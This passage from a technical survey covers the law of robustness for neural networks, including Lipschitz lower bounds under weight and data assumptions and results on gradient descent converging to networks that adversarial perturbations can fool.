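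Smoothness at the training inputs also doesn't guarantee correct predictions near new ones. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds for an attacker who can move each input by up to $\rho$. If a model has a squared training error of $e$ without an attack, its error under attack is at most $(\sqrt{e} + L\rho)^2$ on the training inputs and at least $\sigma^2$ on new inputs. For example, if 5% of labels are flipped and a model with $L = 1$ fits them all exactly, an attack with $\rho = 0.1$ leaves its error at no more than 0.01 on the training inputs, but its error on new inputs is at least 0.19. Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between their law and robustness on new data a "fantastic open problem".

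### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke nevertheless compared the law with experiments on real images, in a discussion they called highly speculative. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained networks of different sizes on MNIST. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at roughly 3 million.

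With $d = 784$, the law's threshold $nd$ is 47 million parameters, well above these sizes. But images of digits vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so Bubeck and Sellke replaced $d$ with an effective dimension between 15 and 150. This gives a threshold of about 1 to 10 million parameters, which overlaps with the range in the experiments. The traditional rule of one parameter per example gives about 60,000.

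Bubeck and Sellke estimated in 2021 that a robust ImageNet model would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. They counted 14 million photographs with about 200,000 pixel values each, and assumed that the effective dimension was roughly a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values. The networks then being trained for robustness on ImageNet had between 100 million and one billion parameters, so they suggested that robust models might not exist yet simply because the networks were too small.

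These figures depend heavily on the effective dimension. If it were 40 instead of 2,000, the threshold for ImageNet would be 560 million parameters, within the range of networks at the time. The estimates also set all constants to 1, and the noise level of the images is unclear. Bubeck and Sellke tentatively treated the examples that good models still get wrong as noise, which is a few per cent of MNIST. Madry and colleagues limited the change to each pixel and measured accuracy on new images, whereas the law concerns Euclidean distance and the fit to the training data. The rough agreement on MNIST is therefore only weak evidence that the law explains why larger networks were more robust.

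## How the law depends on weight size and on the data

The universal law of robustness assumes bounded weights and inputs that satisfy isoperimetry. If the weights can be arbitrarily large, the law fails for some networks with two hidden layers but still holds for two-layer ReLU networks. Without isoperimetry, the lower bound is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, which makes it too weak to imply that the function must be steep.

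### Why a parameter count needs bounded weights

The proof of the universal law uses the number of functions whose parameters lie on a finite grid. If the $p$ parameters range over a set of diameter $W$, the logarithm of this number is roughly $p\ln W$. For a fixed margin $\varepsilon$ below the noise level, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant $L$ is then of order $\sqrt{nd/(p\ln W)}$.

If $W$ is a power of $n$ or $d$, the bound weakens by only a logarithmic factor. Weights as large as $e^d$ weaken it by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, which cancels the gain from isoperimetry. For $n = 60{,}000$, $d = 784$ and a million parameters, such weights reduce the square root in the bound from 6.9 to 0.24. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* points out that great depth can have a similar effect, because the output of a very deep network can change extremely fast with its parameters. If the weights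 are unlimited, the grid is infinite and the proof gives no bound.

Some limit on parameter size is necessary, because a single very large parameter can encode as much information as many small ones. The smooth function with a small peak around each training input takes about $nd$ numbers to describe. If we round each of these to three decimal places and write all the digits one after another, we get a single number, which has about 141 million digits for 60,000 inputs with 784 coordinates. The family of all functions that we can decode from such numbers has only one parameter, but it contains a smooth fit to almost any data set of this size. A law based only on the number of parameters would therefore be false. The law as proved still holds, because $\ln W$ is then of order $nd$ and the lower bound is a constant.

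This family does not consist of neural networks, but the law also fails for some networks. Shmalo cites a construction by Bubeck and Sellke with three layers of weights and no limit on the weights' size. It fits generic data with a Lipschitz constant far below what the law would require for its number of parameters.

A network can also contain information about the data through choices other than the values of its weights. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024) studied sparse networks, in which pruning has removed most connections. According to Peter, their version of the law adds a term to the parameter count for how much the choice of remaining connections reveals about the data.

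### Small weights and random labels

Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, made the weight limit part of the bound. They start from a standard measure of how well a class of functions $\mathcal{F}$ can fit random signs, its Rademacher complexity:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i f(x_i)\right],$$

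where each $\xi_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. If the outputs lie between $-1$ and $1$, the complexity is 1 for a class that can match every pattern of signs, and close to 0 for a class that can barely match any. Let $G$ be the largest complexity that the class attains on any $n/2$ inputs in the unit ball, relative to the length of the longest of these inputs.

The data are generic, with half of the labels $+1$ and half $-1$. Husain and Balle prove that with high probability, every function in the class whose mean squared training error is at most some $\varepsilon < 0.26$ satisfies

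$$L \ge \frac{c}{G}, \qquad c \approx 0.007.$$

The theorem holds for any norm and any class of functions. For networks, they insert known upper bounds on the complexity. If a two-layer network with $m$ neurons has an output weight vector of length at most $A$ and hidden weight vectors of length at most $B$, the result is

$$L \ge \frac{c}{AB}\sqrt{\frac nm}.$$

For a network with $t$ layers of weights, in which the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights add up to at most $B$, the bound is $L \ge c\sqrt{n}/(2B)^t$. The constant $c$ may differ between these bounds. If the attacker's limit applies to each coordinate, the deep bound falls by a further factor of $\sqrt{\log(2d)}$. Husain and Balle conclude that fitting the data without $L$ growing with $n$ takes about $n$ neurons in a two-layer network, or at least on the order of $\log n$ layers in a deep one. They consider bounded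 weights a realistic assumption because common training methods keep weights from growing too much.

These lower bounds rise as the weight limits shrink. Halving $B$ doubles the bound for two-layer networks and multiplies it by 1,024 for ten-layer networks. But smaller weight limits also lower the largest Lipschitz constant that a network in the class can have, so the higher bounds cannot mean that smaller weights make a network steeper.

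A class with very small weights contains no network that fits the labels. A mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ means that the average output on the positive examples exceeds the average on the negative ones by at least $1-\varepsilon$. An inequality in Husain and Balle's proof bounds this difference by about $4G$ when $n$ is large. A network can therefore fit the labels only if $G$ is at least about 0.18, which makes $c/G$ at most 0.04.

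Elementary geometry gives a stronger lower bound on $L$. The two averages differ by at least 0.74, and two inputs on the unit sphere are at most 2 apart, so any function that fits has $L \ge 0.37$. Better constants in the theorem would not make its bound grow with $n$, because $1/G$ stays below about 5.5 whenever a fit exists.

The theorem is correct, but it does not usefully settle the conjecture of Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj for bounded weights. The argument does give a lower limit on the weights. In a two-layer network, $AB$ must be at least about $0.13\sqrt{n/m}$, which is 1.3 for $n = 60{,}000$ and $m = 600$. In a deep network, $(2B)^t$ must be at least of order $\sqrt{n}$, so for fixed $B$ the requirement of $\log n$ layers is a condition for fitting random labels at all. This resembles Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj's earlier bound on a product of weight norms.

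### Two-layer ReLU networks with weights of any size

In a single-author preprint from July 2026, Shmalo proves a bound on $L$ itself with no limit on the weights. The inputs are uniform on the unit sphere in at least three dimensions, or Gaussian with lengths close to 1. For ReLU networks with $m$ neurons, the theorem requires $n$ to be at least of order $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network that fits $\varepsilon$ below the noise level then satisfies

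$$L \ge c\,\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n}{(m+1)\,\log\bigl(C(m+1)nd/\varepsilon\bigr)}}.$$

This is the conjectured rate apart from the logarithm. The result also covers other continuous piecewise-linear activations if each neuron is counted as one ReLU neuron per kink in its activation.

The proof relies on the fact that many different weights can produce the same function. For example, two neurons with the same hidden weights and output weights of $10^6$ and $-10^6$ cancel completely. A ReLU neuron has a kink along the plane where its pre-activation is zero. Shmalo merges all neurons that share a kink plane, replaces those that never switch within the domain by linear terms, and rescales the rest. The function then has the form

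$$f(x) = v\cdot x + b + \sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_j\cdot x - t_j),$$

where every $u_j$ has length 1 and no two kink planes coincide.

The rigidity lemma bounds the coefficients $\alpha_j$. Choose a point on the kink plane of neuron $j$ that lies on no other kink plane. Such a point always exists, because two different planes share at most a set with one dimension fewer, and finitely many such sets cannot cover the plane. Close to this point, all other neurons are linear. If we cross the plane at a right angle, the slope of $f$ therefore jumps by exactly $\alpha_j$. All slopes of a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ lie between $-L$ and $L$, so

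$$|\alpha_j| \le 2L.$$

This version of the lemma is for inputs in a ball. On the unit sphere, a path along the surface generally crosses the plane at a slant, so the lemma becomes $|\alpha_j|\sqrt{1-t_j^2} \le 2L$.

The lemma still holds when neurons nearly cancel. Suppose two neurons have output weights of 10,000 and $-10{,}000$, and their kink planes form a tiny angle. They almost cancel where both are active, but between the planes only one is active, and the slope there is about 10,000.

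After this step, the original weights no longer matter. Shmalo places a grid over the merged coefficients, which all have limits that depend only on $L$, $m$ and $d$. To approximate every such function to within $\eta$, the grid needs a number of functions whose logarithm is at most

$$C\,m\,d\,\log\frac{C\,m\,d\,(2+L)}{\eta}.$$

From here on, the proof follows that of the universal law.

The same argument shows that redundant neurons do not help. If a network has at most $n$ distinct kink planes, $n$ replaces $m$ in the bound, however many neurons the network has. Shared weights do not reduce this count, because a filter has a different kink plane at each position. A convolutional layer with 64 filters of size 3 by 3 by 3 has only 1,728 weights, but at 1,024 positions it produces up to 65,536 kink planes. If the weights are bounded, the universal law can therefore give a much stronger bound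 for such a layer.

### Where the kink argument stops

The rigidity lemma fails for $d = 2$, where the sphere is a circle. A kink plane is a line that meets the circle in only two points, and the kinks of other neurons can fall on the same points. Shmalo takes four points $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ in order on the circle, and four neurons that are active on the arcs $AD$, $BD$, $BC$ and $AC$, with alternating signs. Each point is an end of two arcs, and the two kinks there cancel. When $A$ is very close to $B$ and $C$ is very close to $D$, the sum of the four neurons is almost flat even though each kink is large. In three or more dimensions, a kink plane meets the sphere in a circle or a larger set, so some point of that set is always free of other kinks.

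Smooth activations have no kinks, and their coefficients can grow without making the function steep. Take two neurons that differ only slightly in their constant terms:

$$\frac{\psi(u\cdot x+\eta) - \psi(u\cdot x)}{\eta}.$$

As $\eta$ shrinks, the output weights $\pm 1/\eta$ grow without limit, but the function converges to $\psi'(u\cdot x)$. If $\psi'$ is bounded and changes at a bounded rate, the function also changes at a bounded rate, so no multiple of $L$ can limit the coefficients. For smooth activations, the conjecture therefore remains open at most widths when the weights are unlimited. The universal law still applies when the weights grow no faster than a power of $n$ and $d$.

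For very narrow networks, Shmalo proves the conjecture for every Lipschitz activation by another method. The output of a network with one neuron and an added linear term depends only on the input's dot products with two directions. If we plot the $n$ training inputs by these two numbers, many pairs with opposite labels lie within a distance of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. Two inputs that differ by about this much in the two dot products, and agree in everything else, must also get very different outputs, so $L$ is at least of order $\sqrt{n}$. The argument requires $n$ to be well above $d\log n$, because the two directions can depend on the data. A refined version covers two neurons, and three neurons when $d$ is at least of order $\log(nd)$. With $m$ neurons the plot has $m+1$ dimensions, so close pairs quickly become rare as $m$ grows.

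### The wide end and a numerical test

At the other extreme, Shmalo constructs a network of $2n$ ReLU neurons that fits any labels between $-1$ and $1$ with a Lipschitz constant below 5:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,\rho(x_i\cdot x), \qquad \rho(s) = 4\left[\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(s-\tfrac34\right) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)\right].$$

This is a variant of Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj's network with one neuron per example. Each pair of neurons responds only within about 41 degrees of its training input, and these regions do not overlap if all dot products between different training inputs lie between $-1/8$ and $1/8$. Within a region, the slope along the sphere is at most $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$. The second neuron in each pair is always zero on the unit sphere, because no dot product there exceeds 1, so $n$ neurons would be enough.

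The condition on the dot products needs a high dimension. It almost certainly holds for 50,000 random inputs with $d = 3{,}072$, but many pairs among 60,000 random inputs with $d = 784$ violate it.

This construction matches the lower bound at widths near $n$, up to the logarithm. But the lower bound adds little there, because any two points on the unit sphere with opposite labels already force $L \ge 1$. It is unknown whether two-layer ReLU networks can reach the rate $\sqrt{n/m}$ when $m$ is much smaller than $n$.

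Shmalo also trained two-layer ReLU networks on 192 random inputs with $d = 24$ and random labels. The training reduced the mean squared error below 0.5 while penalising an upper bound on $L$ to favour smooth fits. The measured constant is the largest gradient along the sphere found at 6,000 random points and the training inputs.

| Width m | Measured constant | √(n/m) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5.52 | 2.83 | 1.95 |
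| 96 | 4.88 | 1.41 | 3.45 |
| 384 | 4.75 | 0.71 | 6.72 |

All three networks are steeper than $\sqrt{n/m}$, even though a sampled gradient can only underestimate $L$. This is a weak test of the theorem, which has an unspecified constant and an additional logarithm. At width 384, $\sqrt{n/m}$ is 0.71, which is less than the slope of 1.4 needed to fit two points with opposite labels at a typical distance.

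Using 16 times as many neurons reduced the measured constant by only 14%, whereas $\sqrt{n/m}$ fell by 75%. Either smoother fits exist and the training did not find them, or the lower bound is far from attainable at these sizes. The construction with $2n = 384$ neurons does not show which is true, because at $d = 24$ about half of all pairs violate its condition on the dot products.

### Data without isoperimetry

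Isoperimetry is a strong assumption about real data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* drops it and requires only that the inputs lie in the unit ball, for any chosen norm. With $W$ and $J$ as before (the diameter of the parameter set and the largest rate at which the output changes with the parameters), every model that fits $\varepsilon$ below the noise level then satisfies

$$L \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{32}\sqrt{\frac{n}{p\,\ln(36WJ/\varepsilon) + \ln(2/\delta)}}$$

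with probability at least $1-\delta$. Up to logarithms, this is $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/p}$, which is smaller than the universal law's bound by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$.

The paper presents this as a proof of the two-layer conjecture for weights of polynomial size. But under the square root, the conjecture divides by the number of neurons $m$, while the new bound divides by the number of parameters, which is about $md$. For $n = 60{,}000$, $d = 784$ and $m = 600$, the conjecture gives 10 and the new bound only 0.36, even with all constants set to 1.

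The bound, $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/p}$, is also never much larger than 1. A fit $\varepsilon$ below the noise level needs at least about $n\varepsilon^2$ parameters. The bound equals 1 at that size and falls as parameters are added, so the theorem cannot show that any model is steep.

No theorem for all bounded data could give a much stronger lower bound. Suppose the inputs lie on a sphere inside the $d$-dimensional space, and the sphere's dimension is a large enough multiple of $\log n$. Random points on this sphere are still well separated, and the function with one peak per training input fits them with a constant $L$ and only about $n\log n$ parameters. The paper is therefore right that robust fitting does not always take $nd$ parameters. It also cites networks with a million parameters that fit the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 robustly. These networks are compatible with a weak lower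 bound, but a lower bound cannot show that so few parameters are enough.

A second theorem in the same paper does not count parameters at all. For $d \ge 3$ and any function that fits $\varepsilon$ below the noise level,

$$L \ge c\,\varepsilon\,n^{1/d}$$

with high probability, where the paper's constants make $c$ less than $1/768$. The unit ball has room for only a limited number of well-separated points. Among $n$ points, typical neighbours are no more than about $n^{-1/d}$ apart, and noise often gives neighbours different labels.

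Like Husain and Balle's proof, this one uses Rademacher complexity, but it applies it to the class of all functions with Lipschitz constant at most $L$. The complexity of this class is at most of order $L\,n^{-1/d}$. Fitting the data requires the complexity to be large enough, and therefore $L$ to be large enough, so here the argument does give a lower bound on steepness.

In high dimensions, this bound is practically constant. With $n = 60{,}000$ and $d = 784$, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.01. The bound matters when the data have few dimensions. For the same $n$, $n^{1/d}$ is 2.1 at $d = 15$, the low end of Bubeck and Sellke's estimate for MNIST, and 39 at $d = 3$. The paper calls this a curse of big data, since more noisy examples make any perfect fit steeper. Like the universal law, the bound applies only to models that fit the noise.

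The paper also proves that with fewer than $\frac12(4L)^d$ examples, for any method that returns functions with Lipschitz constant at most $L$, there is a data distribution on which the method's expected error on new inputs exceeds the noise level by at least $1/4$. For $L = 1$ and $d = 10$, that threshold is about 524,000 examples. This is a worst case, in which no pattern lets the method infer the labels in one region from those in another.

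### Heavier tails, mixtures and dependent samples

Peter keeps the factor $d$ and relaxes the assumptions on the data one at a time. The results use the complexity term $Q$ from the explicit version of the universal law. $Q$ is the number of parameters times a logarithm, plus a small term for the failure probability.

Isoperimetry requires the probability of a deviation $t$ to fall like $e^{-t^2}$, as for a Gaussian. Peter shows that the same lower bound on $L$ holds if the probability falls only like $e^{-t}$, provided $Q \le 61n$. This extends the law to log-concave distributions, whose density has a concave logarithm, if the variance in every direction is at most of order $1/d$. Examples are uniform distributions on convex bodies and products of two-sided exponential distributions. With the best available estimate for such distributions, the bound on $L$ is weaker by a factor of about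 $\sqrt{\log d}$.

The condition on $Q$ restricts the theorem to fairly small models. For $n = 60{,}000$, it allows fewer than a million parameters, far below the $nd = 47$ million at which the universal law would permit a constant $L$. The condition is needed because a sum of terms with exponential tails behaves like a Gaussian only for moderate deviations. For a larger family of functions, the proof must consider rarer deviations, where the exponential tails dominate. Peter proves that some restriction of this kind is unavoidable, but does not prove that 61 is the right number.

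For mixtures of several isoperimetric distributions, the straightforward argument uses the largest of their constants $c$, and a larger $c$ weakens the bound. Peter instead uses the average constant, weighted by how often each component occurs. Suppose 99% of inputs come from a component with $c = 1$ and 1% from one ten times as wide, with $c = 100$. The average is 1.99, and the lower bound on $L$ is about seven times as high as with $c = 100$. The theorem assumes that the label depends on the component only through the input, and it requires enough examples for the sample to reflect the mixture's proportions.

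The last extension on the data side covers inputs that depend on one another, such as successive states of a physical system. Peter assumes that the inputs form a stationary Markov chain, in which each input depends on the past only through the previous input, and that the label noise is independent across examples once the inputs are fixed. Because the proof compares the model's outputs with this noise, most of it still applies, and the rate stays at $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

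However, $Q$ must again stay below a multiple of $n$, here $n\varepsilon\sqrt{\gamma}/2{,}709$, where $\gamma \le 1$ measures how quickly the dependence fades. Even with $\varepsilon = \gamma = 1$ and 60,000 examples, this allows at most five parameters. Peter did not optimise the constants, so the theorem is informative about the rate in small models but gives no usable numerical bound.

### Several outputs, other losses and classifiers

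The universal law concerns models with a single output, but a classifier with $K$ classes usually has $K$ outputs. Peter measures the steepness of such a model in two ways. One is the usual Lipschitz constant, with Euclidean length for both the input and the vector of outputs. The other is the Frobenius Lipschitz constant, which is the square root of the sum of the squared constants of the separate outputs and is up to $\sqrt{K}$ times as large. The law holds for the Frobenius constant at the original rate, for any $K$. It also holds at that rate for the usual constant if the label noise is independent of the input. Otherwise, the lower bound on the usual constant is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$.

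Das, Batra and Srivastava (2025) had already proved a law for several outputs and for Bregman divergences, a broader family of losses that includes the squared error and the cross-entropy. For all these losses, the best prediction at an input is the average label there, so fitting below the noise level means the same as before. According to Peter, their bound for the squared error falls like $1/K$ and needs a number of examples that grows like $K^3$. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Peter's bound is about 32 times smaller than the single-output bound, and theirs is 1,000 times smaller.

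For classifiers, von Berg and colleagues replace the Lipschitz constant with the average distance $S$ from an input to the decision boundary, which does not change when the scores are rescaled. Isoperimetry does not apply directly to the classifier because its output jumps at the boundary. They instead use the signed distance to the boundary, which is positive on one side and negative on the other. This function has Lipschitz constant 1 however irregular the classifier is. In the resulting law, $S$ takes the place of $1/L$.

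The classifier need not come from a smooth score function, so the law also covers networks with rounded weights and activations. The version with the rate $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$ requires the input space to be connected and the region of one class to include its boundary. Without these conditions, the upper bound on the average distance is weaker by a factor of $\sqrt{p/n}$, which is about 4 for a million parameters and 60,000 examples. For infinite families of classifiers, von Berg and colleagues use a different measure, based on the gap between class scores.

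The scale $1/L$ also limits a guarantee by More and colleagues. If a network fits the training data exactly and an attacker then moves the training inputs by up to $\rho$, the error is at most $(L\rho)^2$. For labels of $\pm 1$, always predicting zero has an error of 1, so the guarantee is useful only when $\rho$ is below $1/L$. If the labels are noisy, the universal law implies that $1/L$ is at most of order $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{p/(nd)}$. For a million parameters, 60,000 examples, $d = 784$ and purely random labels, this bound is about 0.15, ignoring constants, or roughly a tenth of the typical distance between two inputs.

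## Training that favours small weights

A network with enough parameters to fit its training data smoothly may still learn a steeper fit. One reason is that gradient descent on the usual classification losses favours networks whose weights are small relative to their outputs. This preference influences which decision boundary the network learns, but small weights alone do not protect it from adversarial perturbations, since rescaling the network leaves the boundary unchanged.

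### Margin in weight space

For an example with label $y = \pm 1$, the logistic loss is $\ln(1+e^{-y f(x)})$ and the exponential loss is $e^{-y f(x)}$. Neither reaches zero at any finite output. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, larger outputs always lower the loss, so the weights keep growing and only their direction can converge.

Take a two-layer ReLU network with constant terms,

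$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^m v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x + b_j),$$

and let $\theta$ be the vector of all its weights and constant terms. Multiplying $\theta$ by $\alpha > 0$ multiplies the output by $\alpha^2$, so the ratio

$$\min_i \frac{y_i f(x_i)}{\|\theta\|^2}$$

depends only on the direction of $\theta$. This ratio is the margin in weight space. Maximising it amounts to finding the smallest $\|\theta\|$ for which $y_i f(x_i) \ge 1$ at every training example.

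Training moves towards a large margin because the examples with the smallest outputs come to dominate the gradient. Under the exponential loss, example $i$ enters the weight update with a factor of $e^{-y_i f(x_i)}$. If $y_i f(x_i)$ is 20 for one example and 30 for another, the first has a factor about 22,000 times as large. If the direction of $\theta$ converges, the updates must eventually point along $\theta$ itself. After rescaling the network so that the smallest $y_i f(x_i)$ is 1, this means

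$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta f(x_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_i = 0 \text{ whenever } y_i f(x_i) > 1.$$

These and the requirement that every $y_i f(x_i)$ is at least 1 are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the first-order optimality conditions for minimising the norm at a given margin. Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved that gradient flow converges in direction to a network satisfying them if the average loss ever falls below $1/n$. Their theorem holds for any width, data and starting weights. But the conditions are necessary but not sufficient for optimality, and the limit need not have the smallest norm, even among nearby networks.

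### A large margin with a nearby boundary

For a linear classifier $f(x) = w\cdot x$, the ratio $y\,f(x)/\|w\|$ is the distance from a correctly classified $x$ to the decision boundary, so the classifier with the largest margin is also the most robust on the training data. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example showing that this does not always hold for ReLU networks.

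The data are $d$ inputs $x_i$, where $x_i$ has the value $\sqrt{d}$ in coordinate $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Half of them have the label $+1$ and half $-1$. One network has a neuron for each example, with $w_j = 2x_j/d$, $b_j = -1$ and $v_j = y_j$. Another uses $w_j = x_j/d$ and $b_j = 0$ instead. Both output exactly $y_i$ at every $x_i$. So does a third network, which has only two neurons, one for each class:

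$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\tfrac1d\sum_{y_i=1} x_i\cdot x\Bigr) - \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\tfrac1d\sum_{y_i=-1} x_i\cdot x\Bigr).$$

The table compares them at $d = 784$, where the inputs have length 28. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a constant and dividing its output weight by the same constant does not change the function, so the table uses the scaling with the smallest norm.

| Network | Squared weight norm | Distance from each input to the boundary |
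|---|---|---|
| One neuron per example, constant term −1 | 1,572 | 14 |
| One neuron per example, no constant term | 56 | 1.4 |
| One neuron per class, no constant term | 2.8 | 1.0 |

All three networks have the same outputs on the training data, so the one with the smallest norm has the largest margin in weight space, but its decision boundary is the closest to the training examples. In the first network, as in Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj's smooth fit, each neuron responds only near its own example, so a perturbation shorter than 14 can affect only one neuron. In the second network, the neurons of all other examples are exactly at their kinks, so a short step can switch on all 392 neurons of the opposite class at once. The constant terms that make the first network robust also account for nearly all of its extra norm.

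### Nearly orthogonal training data

Vardi and colleagues prove that every network satisfying the KKT conditions has this weakness if its training inputs are nearly orthogonal. Suppose the $n$ inputs have length $\sqrt{d}$ and no two have a dot product larger than $q$ in absolute value. If $q \le a d$ for some constant $a < 1$, a network with at least $n$ neurons can fit all the labels so that changing its prediction on any training input takes a perturbation longer than $\frac{1-a}{4}\sqrt{d}$. This network is the first network of the example with adjusted constants.

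For the theorem on trained networks, each label must make up at least a share $c$ of the examples, and

$$n \le \frac{d+1}{3(q+1)}.$$

Then there is a single vector $z$, a positive multiple of $\sum_i y_i x_i$, with length at most of order $\frac1c\sqrt{d/n}$. Subtracting $z$ from any positive training example, or adding it to any negative one, flips the output of every network that satisfies the KKT conditions.

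Relative to the length of the inputs, this perturbation is of order $1/(c\sqrt{n})$, so the dimension cancels and matters only because it limits $n$. If the dot products stay bounded, $n$ can be proportional to $d$, and the relative perturbation is of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, as in random networks. Random inputs have dot products of order $\sqrt{d}$, which limits $n$ to about $\sqrt{d}/\log d$ and makes the bound on the relative perturbation about $d^{-1/4}$. At $d = 784$, the limit is typically five examples for random inputs. Even for exactly orthogonal inputs it is 261, a third of the number in the example above.

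The bound doesn't depend on the width or the starting weights. The vector $z$ depends only on the data, so it works for every example and every network that training might converge to. This is consistent with the universal perturbations seen in experiments and with the finding that perturbations made for one network can fool others.

The proof begins by applying the KKT conditions to each neuron:

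$$w_j = v_j\sum_i \lambda_i y_i s_{ij}\, x_i, \qquad b_j = v_j\sum_i \lambda_i y_i s_{ij}.$$

The value of $s_{ij}$ is 1 if neuron $j$ is active at $x_i$, 0 if it is inactive, and anything from 0 to 1 if $x_i$ is at the kink. These equations alone rule out the robust network. Its neuron $j$ is active only at $x_j$, so $b_j$ would have to equal the coefficient of $x_j$ in $w_j$, but that coefficient is $2/d$ and $b_j$ is $-1$.

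To prove that all other KKT networks are vulnerable, Vardi and colleagues first show that every training example has an output of exactly $\pm 1$. They then move a positive example in the direction of $-\sum_i y_i x_i$. Because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, this cannot raise the pre-activation of any neuron with a positive output weight, and it raises the pre-activations of neurons with negative output weights ("negative neurons"). Some negative neurons may be inactive at first, but the KKT conditions limit how far their pre-activations can be below zero. If $\Lambda_j = |v_j|\sum_i \lambda_i s_{ij}$, the pre-activation of negative neuron $j$ is at least $-(q+1)\Lambda_j$, and subtracting $\eta\sum_i y_i x_i$ from the example raises it by at least $\eta(d-nq)\Lambda_j$. The pre-activation of every negative neuron is therefore at least zero by $\eta = (q+1)/(d-nq)$, and any further movement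 lowers the output. The negative neurons must also be strong enough to produce $-1$ at the negative examples, so a second short step is enough to bring the output from $+1$ to $-1$.

An extension needs these assumptions only for examples whose outputs lie exactly on the margin. The data set can then be any size, but the theorem guarantees perturbations only for those examples.

Vardi and colleagues also tested much larger data sets than the theorem allows. They trained networks of 1,000 neurons on random inputs with random labels, for $d$ between 100 and 1,000 and $n$ from $d^{0.5}$ to $d^{1.5}$, which is more than 31,000 examples at $d = 1{,}000$. At least 92% of the examples were within 10% of the smallest margin, and a step well below $\sqrt{d}$ along one direction flipped the network's classification of all of these. With $n = d$, changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons hardly affected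 the step length. At the larger widths, the networks had more neurons than the robust construction needs, so a shortage of parameters cannot explain their sensitivity. To get close to the limit, the researchers kept raising the learning rate until the loss fell below $10^{-30}$, far lower than in ordinary training.

### Clustered data and new inputs

The theorem for nearly orthogonal data applies only to training examples and requires fewer examples than dimensions. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both restrictions by assuming that the data form clusters. Each input is one of $k$ cluster centres of length $\sqrt{d}$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma \le 1$ in every coordinate, and all inputs in a cluster have the same label. The centres, rather than the training inputs, must be nearly orthogonal.

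With at least $k\ln^2 d$ training examples, every cluster is likely to appear in the training data. Frei and colleagues prove that every KKT network then classifies new inputs correctly with high probability, however many neurons it has. The data set may be much larger than $d$, as long as it does not grow faster than every power of $d$. A robust network also exists. It has one neuron per cluster, and flipping its output at a typical new input takes a perturbation longer than $\sqrt{d}/8$. But for KKT networks, a perturbation of length at most order

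$$\frac1c\sqrt{\frac dk}$$

flips nearly all new inputs, where $c$ is again the smaller class's share, now counted in clusters. The direction is the sum of all cluster centres, each multiplied by its label.

The same property makes KKT networks both accurate and vulnerable. Together, the neurons with positive output weights have a sizeable component along every positive cluster centre, and those with negative output weights have one along every negative centre, so a new input from any cluster gets the right sign. But the network also responds to perturbations along all $k$ centres at once. Frei and colleagues compare it to the linear classifier with weight vector $\frac1d\sum_j y_j\mu_j$, where $\mu_j$ is the centre of cluster $j$ and $y_j$ its label. This classifier's output has size about 1 and its gradient has length about $\sqrt{k/d}$, so the decision boundary is about $\sqrt{d/k}$ from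 the input. The robust network, by contrast, responds to only one centre near any given input.

The law of robustness does not explain this sensitivity, because neither label noise nor a lack of parameters is involved. The weights also grow without limit, which takes the network far outside the lazy regime. Robust classification is possible on these data, since even a one-nearest-neighbour classifier withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt{d}$ if the clusters are tight.

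The theorem's assumptions are hard to meet at realistic sizes. For $d = 3{,}072$ and exactly orthogonal centres, the theorem allows nine clusters if $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{d}$. With $\sigma = 1$, even two clusters require more than a million dimensions. The assumptions also imply that the classes are linearly separable, although Frei and colleagues conjecture that the result extends to larger numbers of clusters, for which the classes are no longer linearly separable.

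### Neurons that learn averages

The KKT conditions show that the trained network is vulnerable without identifying the function it computes. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured the answer for training that starts from very small random weights. They rescale the data so that the centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are orthogonal and have length 1. According to the conjecture, a ReLU network learns, up to scale,

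$$F(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_{y_j = 1}\mu_j\cdot x\Bigr) - \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_{y_j=-1}\mu_j\cdot x\Bigr),$$

which is the two-neuron network from the example with cluster centres in place of training inputs. When the noise is small, Min and Vidal show that perturbations slightly longer than $1/\sqrt{k}$ flip $F$ at typical inputs and that slightly shorter ones do not. No classifier can do much better than $\sqrt2/2 \approx 0.71$, half the distance between two centres. For $k = 10$, the critical length of $F$ is 0.32, less than half of this optimum, and for $k = 100$ it is 0.1.

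*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) then proved that gradient descent does learn such averages. The proof assumes fixed output weights, small random starting weights and exactly orthogonal cluster centres. Each hidden neuron's weight vector converges to a weighted average of the cluster centres with nearly equal coefficients, and the resulting network is vulnerable to perturbations at the $\sqrt{d/k}$ scale given by Frei and colleagues.

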